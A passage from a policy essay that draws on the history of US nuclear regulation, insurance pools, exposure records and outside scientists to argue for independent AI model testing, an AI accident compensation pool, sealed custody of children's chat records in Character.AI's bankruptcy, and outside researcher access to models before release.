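Attitudes took longer to change. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. Radiation doses to workers at civilian plants fell considerably in the following decades, though the accident probably contributed as much as the reorganization.

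How much regulation slowed nuclear power is disputed. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1975 to the end of the century, and critics blame the regulator. But growth in electricity demand had slowed and interest rates had risen, which would have stopped many of those projects anyway.

Congress left the weapons plants out of the split, so the Energy Department went on supervising its own production. Rocky Flats broke waste laws under this arrangement until the FBI raided it in 1989. Outside enforcement then slowed the weapons program, because the plant stopped making plutonium pits that year and never resumed. The country could accept this because the Cold War was ending. If outsiders had enforced the law from the beginning, the plant might have had to solve its waste problem while it was still small.

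This history suggests that the office that tests AI models should be separate from the department that promotes their export, including for military systems, where secrecy makes the conflict of interest worst.

### Paying before the accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up compensation for nuclear accidents before any serious one had happened at a commercial reactor. At first each large reactor carried $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of all the others must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and the pool together now provide about $16 billion.

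Under this arrangement, insurers began giving evacuated families money for living expenses within days of the Three Mile Island accident, and they eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. About 2,000 people also sued, saying that radiation had made them ill, but the courts dismissed their claims for lack of evidence that the doses had been high enough. Advance funding can settle who pays, but victims still have to prove what caused their illness.

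The act did not slow reactor construction, since its purpose was to get companies to build reactors they would otherwise have considered too risky. Its main drawback is that it limits what the industry must pay, which amounts to a subsidy. But the pool is better designed than the weapons contractors' indemnity, because each owner has a financial interest in the safety of the other owners' reactors.

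A similar pool for AI would have helped the families now waiting on Character.AI's bankruptcy, but it would be expensive for small companies. A charge of one dollar a year for each of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would have come to about $1.7 million a month, nearly a third of the $5.3 million it took in during its best month. Lawmakers would also have to define an AI accident, which is harder than defining a radiation release.

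### Records and outside scientists

The nuclear program's least disruptive remedies were records and honest reporting. Film badges did not slow production, and workers with good records could at least get an estimate of their dose. Civilian reactor operators must report accidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes the reports. Reporting takes staff time but rarely stops a plant. California's reporting law for AI companies does not provide the same openness.

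AI companies already keep exposure records without being told to, because they store users' chats. These chats reveal far more about a person than a radiation film badge does. Character.AI's buyer will get the chats of adult users, but no accounts or data of anyone under 18. If the company deletes the children's chats, it will protect their privacy but may destroy the evidence that a family needs to sue later. An independent custodian could instead hold the children's chats under seal.

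Jones wants the court to look at another set of records before the sale. Character.AI told a prospective buyer that it had tracked where each model's training data came from and what users had consented to. Deleting a child's chats would not remove what a model had learned from them. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy any models it had built with personal data improperly collected from young children. Nobody could recover the iodine that Hanford's stacks released, but a court can order a company to delete a model, at least if nobody has released copies.

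Outside scientists found some of the most important evidence in the nuclear cases without delaying any weapon. Edward Martell's study of the soil near Rocky Flats and the St. Louis survey of baby teeth both depended on material that had already left the government's control. Similarly, outside researchers can test an AI model once a company has released it, but they need an invitation to examine one still used only internally. The model that led OpenAI to pause in September 2026 was one of these internal models.

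A legal right of access before release would delay releases somewhat. The voluntary federal framework allows up to 30 days, less than half of the ten weeks that Hanford added to its fuel cooling time after the war. Once the longer cooling time was routine, it did not slow Hanford's production. Testing could likewise avoid slowing AI development if companies start on the next model while outsiders examine the last one. A company would still release its model up to a month later than a rival that skipped the tests, so the rule would have to apply to all American developers, though Chinese developers could ignore it.
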